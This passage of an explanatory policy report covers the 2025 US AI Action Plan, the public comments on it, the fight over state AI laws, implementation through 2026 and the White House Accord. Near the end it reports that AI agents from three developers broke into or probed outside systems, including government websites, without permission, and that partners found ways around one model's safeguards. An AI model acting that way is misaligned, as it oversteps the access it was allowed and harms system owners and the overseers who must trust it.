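Energy caused little disagreement. Anthropic predicted that by 2027 developers would need about five gigawatts to train a single frontier model. It wanted faster permits and the use of federal land for power plants and data centres. OpenAI complained that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete, and suggested a national security waiver from environmental review. It also wanted Trump to prioritise data centres' orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make AI companies report on their models.

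Both companies also wanted to sell more to the government. Anthropic proposed that agencies find every task in which staff process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. OpenAI said federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. It suggested a faster route with criteria it could easily meet, such as American incorporation and a top-20 model.

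### What everyone else wanted

More than 9,000 of the comments came from individuals, nearly all of them worried about copyright, according to IAPP. Another 755 came from organisations, including companies, universities, non-profits and state governments. Many of these organisations wanted investment in AI education and the power grid, as the AI companies did. But their most common requests also included privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, and even some that favoured faster development saw a need for safeguards. None of these protections appeared in the July plan.

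Carvão and colleagues describe what several advocacy groups wanted. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights pointed to wrongful arrests and refused loans, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to have a say before agencies bought AI tools, partly to "weed out bogus products". The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery asked for records that would let people trace how a system reached a decision about them. A group at Harvard's Allen Lab warned that AI could fabricate scandals and manipulate voters. In July 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups published an alternative, the People's AI Action Plan.

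Universities mostly asked for research, education and closer work with industry. Carnegie Mellon wanted AI taught across all subjects rather than as a separate field. Some companies outside the technology industry were friendlier to regulation than the AI developers were. Johnson & Johnson said regulation had "a key role" in promoting responsible use, although the company preferred voluntary standards.

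Few commenters focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The Harvard researchers call the safety advocates a small coalition and name Anthropic as the most vocal. Their other example is Intel, whose requests were largely about secure hardware. Another commenter, the Frontier Model Forum, describes itself in its *FMF Response* (2025) as an industry-supported non-profit that develops best practices for managing the most significant risks to national security.

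### Studies of the comments

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068. The model assigned each comment to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and labeled it with up to two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist" or "Public Interest AI". It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, leaving 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

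The researchers found that nearly all the technology companies wanted American leadership and light regulation, but that they disagreed about openness, testing and export controls. Companies seldom mentioned discrimination, which was a central concern for the advocacy groups. The close reading supports these findings well, although Anthropic is misquoted.

The worldview labels are less reliable. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of them, but both models could be wrong where they agreed. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand and report no accuracy score against human coders. They also told Gemini to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition, which OSTP's request had practically invited people to do. The "Civil Society" group is very mixed and includes JPMorgan Chase, the US Chamber of Commerce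 and individual artists. The comments also can't be the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that the study calls them, because people chose whether to write.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to compare the topics of the comments with those of the plan. They found that individuals wrote about AI's effects on life while other groups wrote more about its development, and that the plan mostly reflected the concerns of the private sector. This resemblance doesn't show that the private sector influenced the plan, because Trump and OSTP had announced their priorities before anyone commented, and many companies wrote their comments to fit those priorities.

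*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 paper by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington, examined the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI. For comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals gave fewer than businesses. The team looked for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information and found few in the comments themselves. It did not measure the quality of the evidence or whether officials used it.

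The result may not hold for the action plan, because Tran and colleagues do not say, even in their appendix, how many of the 2,664 comments answered OSTP's request. They began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were under two pages. If they started with all 10,068 of OSTP's published responses, at least 6,822 of the dropped comments were among them. They also removed form letters. They print two nearly identical examples, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small business with clients in the entertainment industry. Both say that AI companies took their work without consent or payment and now compete with them for clients.

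Counting citations can also mislead. Five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's submission cite the company's own publications or an essay by its chief executive, but one of those five cites its test results on biological weapons, which few outsiders could have produced.

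## What did the AI Action Plan contain, and what became of it?

The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline in EO 14179. The three officials Trump had made responsible for the plan signed it: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also national security adviser.

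America's AI Action Plan calls its contents "policy recommendations" in its introduction, which Ernest Chiang reprints on a personal website. The plan is neither a law nor an executive order, so it gives agencies no new powers or money and puts no duties on companies. Agencies can act on many of the recommendations under their existing powers, but others need a presidential order, a new regulation or money from Congress.

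Counts of the plan's recommendations vary. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* gives the usual figure of more than 90. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 103, and Justin Curl's index lists roughly 125 to 150, depending on how one counts joint actions.

### Three pillars and three orders

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio sorted the plan's recommendations into 30 policy areas under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders directing federal agencies to carry out parts of it.

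The innovation pillar is the longest. In it, America's AI Action Plan recommended that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and that agencies give a frontier language model to every employee whose work could benefit. It favoured open-weight models but let developers decide whether to release them. It also proposed a financial market in computing power, so that startups could buy it for short periods without signing long contracts. One of the three orders, on "woke AI", belongs to this pillar.

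*America's AI Action Plan* proposed exempting more data centre work from full environmental review and opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the energy section backs geothermal, fission and fusion power but leaves out solar and wind. Trump's order on permits, EO 14318, covers data centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts of electricity or have $500 million from their main sponsor, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

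The third pillar combines selling American AI to friendly countries with keeping it from rivals. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models and applications, and federal lenders would help finance the exports. EO 14320 gave Commerce 90 days to set up this programme. Commerce would also restrict exports of the component systems used in chipmaking machines, since many of these components had no export controls. The United States could use tariffs against allies that sold rivals the goods it restricted.

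### The recommendations on risk

Unlike EO 14179, the plan has a good deal on safety testing. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full text, acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within human direction) and robustness against attack. The stated reason is military, because an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would want much the same work done.

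America's AI Action Plan also called for an "evaluations ecosystem". NIST would write guidelines to help agencies test AI for their own purposes, and science agencies would fund research on how to measure models. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. Regulators would explore using such tests when they apply existing law.

CAISI would lead testing of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also check foreign models for backdoors. The officials reasoned that because American models are ahead, their dangerous capabilities are ones adversaries will soon have.

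This testing would take place "in partnership with" the developers. The plan would not require them to submit models or report training runs, and it would give the government no power to delay a release after a bad result. Biden's order had not required companies to submit their models for government testing either, but it had required them to report the results of their own tests. A willing company can give testers better access and more technical help than a reluctant one, but a developer with an alarming model could decline to take part.

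The recommendation on DNA synthesis is firmer. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen each order by comparing its sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Under the plan, every institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on assurances. The requirement wouldn't cover privately funded laboratories. OSTP would also help suppliers share data about suspicious customers, so that a customer rejected by one company couldn't simply order from another.

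The AI Action Plan called for the government's playbooks for cybersecurity emergencies to cover AI and to have security chiefs consult their agency's Chief AI Officer. A new centre at Homeland Security would share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure. The plan encouraged people to share information about vulnerabilities but didn't require developers to report incidents.

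Under the plan, Commerce and the White House would "explore" using location features on advanced chips to detect smuggling. One method is to time a chip's replies to servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is near the server. The plan does not specify whether chipmakers would have to include such a feature.

### Old cases, NIST's framework and "objective" models

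Some of the most disputed recommendations concern work that agencies had already finished. The plan calls for a review of all Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they don't rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC would also try to change or cancel past orders and settlements that impose such a burden. In December 2025, the FTC acted on this by setting aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tools could generate fake customer reviews. Supporters see this as correcting overreach, since the service also had honest uses. But the FTC enforces general consumer protection law, which people usually cite when they argue that AI needs no special rules.

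The plan also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Kratsios and his colleagues may have been thinking of its generative AI companion, which does. Because the framework is voluntary, the edits would not change anyone's legal duties.

The third dispute is over political bias. The plan would limit federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and EO 14319 put this into effect. Agencies may buy only models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, with exceptions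 for national security systems.

Trump defended the order as a decision about what the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. That distinction is legally sound but weaker in practice, because a company that sells one model to everyone may adjust it for everyone. Neutrality is also hard to judge from the order itself. In the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), Trump singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI, so vendors can clearly see which bias concerns him most.

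The burden is fairly light. The House Science Committee notes that a developer can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as its evaluations. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in guidance M-26-04 to write the principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies.

### The fight over state laws

On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year version. America's AI Action Plan pursues part of the same aim through federal funding. Agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit awards where the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it doesn't explain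 how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), he gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list were to lose access to certain federal broadband money, namely what remains after they have paid for building networks.
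- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

A President can't preempt state law by executive order. Preemption requires a federal statute, or an agency acting under one, and the courts decide whether federal and state law really conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

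Federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC argues, roughly, that a company would break that law if a state made it change a model's accurate answer to avoid unequal results. Since the company couldn't obey both laws, federal law would override the state's. In July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that would apply this reasoning to laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The claim that such laws require deception also looks doubtful, since a duty to check a hiring tool for discrimination doesn't obviously force anyone to make false statements.

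The courts never ruled on Colorado's law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado's legislators had amended the law before. California, by contrast, adopted laws in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

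Congress has passed nothing so far. In March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a bipartisan House draft followed in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of models. The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Her version has better prospects from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

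### Did the companies get what they asked for?

Many of the commenters' requests reached the plan. CSET lists open models, faster permits, pressure on state regulation, better security for laboratories and data centres, and interpretability research among them. But OpenAI and Google had wanted full preemption for frontier models and got only funding conditions. Anthropic had wanted limits on the H20 chip, and many commenters, including Google, had stressed that America needs skilled immigrants, but the plan mentions neither the chip nor immigration.

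Copyright, the subject of most comments from individuals, is also missing from the recommended actions. But in his speech at the launch, Trump said that developers couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book that a model learns from. Five months later, in EO 14365, he called for a national framework to ensure that "copyrights are respected". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*. OpenAI had asked for that kind of help in March 2025.

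A match between a submission and the plan doesn't show that lobbying succeeded, because many of these ideas were already circulating in Washington. In December 2024, before Trump took office, a bipartisan House task force published 89 recommendations. The House Science Committee finds that many of them align with the plan, including wider access to computing power and better evaluations. The commenters also disagreed with one another on exports and openness, so almost any plan would have matched somebody's submission. A match would be better evidence of influence if only one company had made the request and officials had shown no interest in it beforehand.

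### Supporters and critics

Business reaction was favorable. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its attention to AI's benefits, in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, backed the measures on permits, infrastructure and training. CSET thought the plan's focus on near-term steps was not necessarily a weakness, because it reflected many of the commenters' recommendations.

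The People's AI Action Plan, the alternative from labour, consumer, civil rights and environmental groups, starts instead from the question of who benefits. The coalition argued that lobbyists for technology and oil companies should not write the rules for AI at the expense of workers, families, clean air and water. The administration could answer that anyone was free to comment, and that its own plan includes retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to study AI's effects on work. That answer is only partial, because retraining helps workers after they have lost their jobs, and nothing in the administration's plan gives workers or neighbours of a data centre more say in what gets built.

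The other main criticism is that the plan relies on voluntary cooperation to address dangers it describes as serious. Its defenders reasonably reply that the science of testing was immature in 2025 and a law might have locked in the wrong tests. Building expertise at CAISI first was close to what Anthropic had proposed. But this argument only justifies delaying a law, and it gets weaker as the tests improve and the models become more dangerous.

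### What agencies had done by August 2026

The most detailed audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). As of 27 August 2026, it rated seven of the 103 recommendations as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

| Recommendation | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask which federal rules hinder AI | OSTP did so in September 2025 |
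| Test models for security risks | CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary one of Kimi K3 |
| Enforce DNA screening | No new enforcement system or data sharing made public; a 2024 framework based on suppliers' attestations still applied |
| Set security standards for AI data centres | NIST had published a first draft |
| Speed up permits | At least two data centre projects were in the fast-track process, with no proof yet of shorter waits |
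| Open federal land | The Energy Department had chosen four sites; no data centre was finished |
| Export full-stack packages | Commerce had 78 applications but had named no winners |
| Create a market in computing power | No federal market existed |

"Completed" here means that an agency had produced a public document or programme. The Wilson Center acknowledges that progress was best where an agency only had to issue a document, and slower where the work needed construction, money or foreign partners. Some of the progress also began before the plan. The Energy Department, for instance, had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025.

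Agencies' own use of AI grew quickly. The General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models, and the Pentagon said in June 2026 that its GenAI.mil service had passed 1.5 million users, according to GovCIO Media.

The plan's proposals on risk have fewer documented results. The three CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center names all cover Chinese models, so the public can learn little from them about the dangers of American ones. CAISI may have tested American models privately. DNA screening, the firmest of the plan's safety proposals, made the least visible progress. In June 2026 the government separately used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to an American system, Anthropic's Mythos/Fable, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

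### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the question of voluntary safety had become urgent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites in OpenAI's case. By the end of the month, Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

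On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Under the one-page text, each company is to have internal controls, a team to oversee them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee to review the findings. The auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promise to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

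Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't rule out stricter requirements.

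The accord goes beyond the Action Plan by including outside audits. The plan had proposed government testing but no such audits. Their weakness, as in financial auditing, is that the company being audited hires the auditor.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the White House published a set it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
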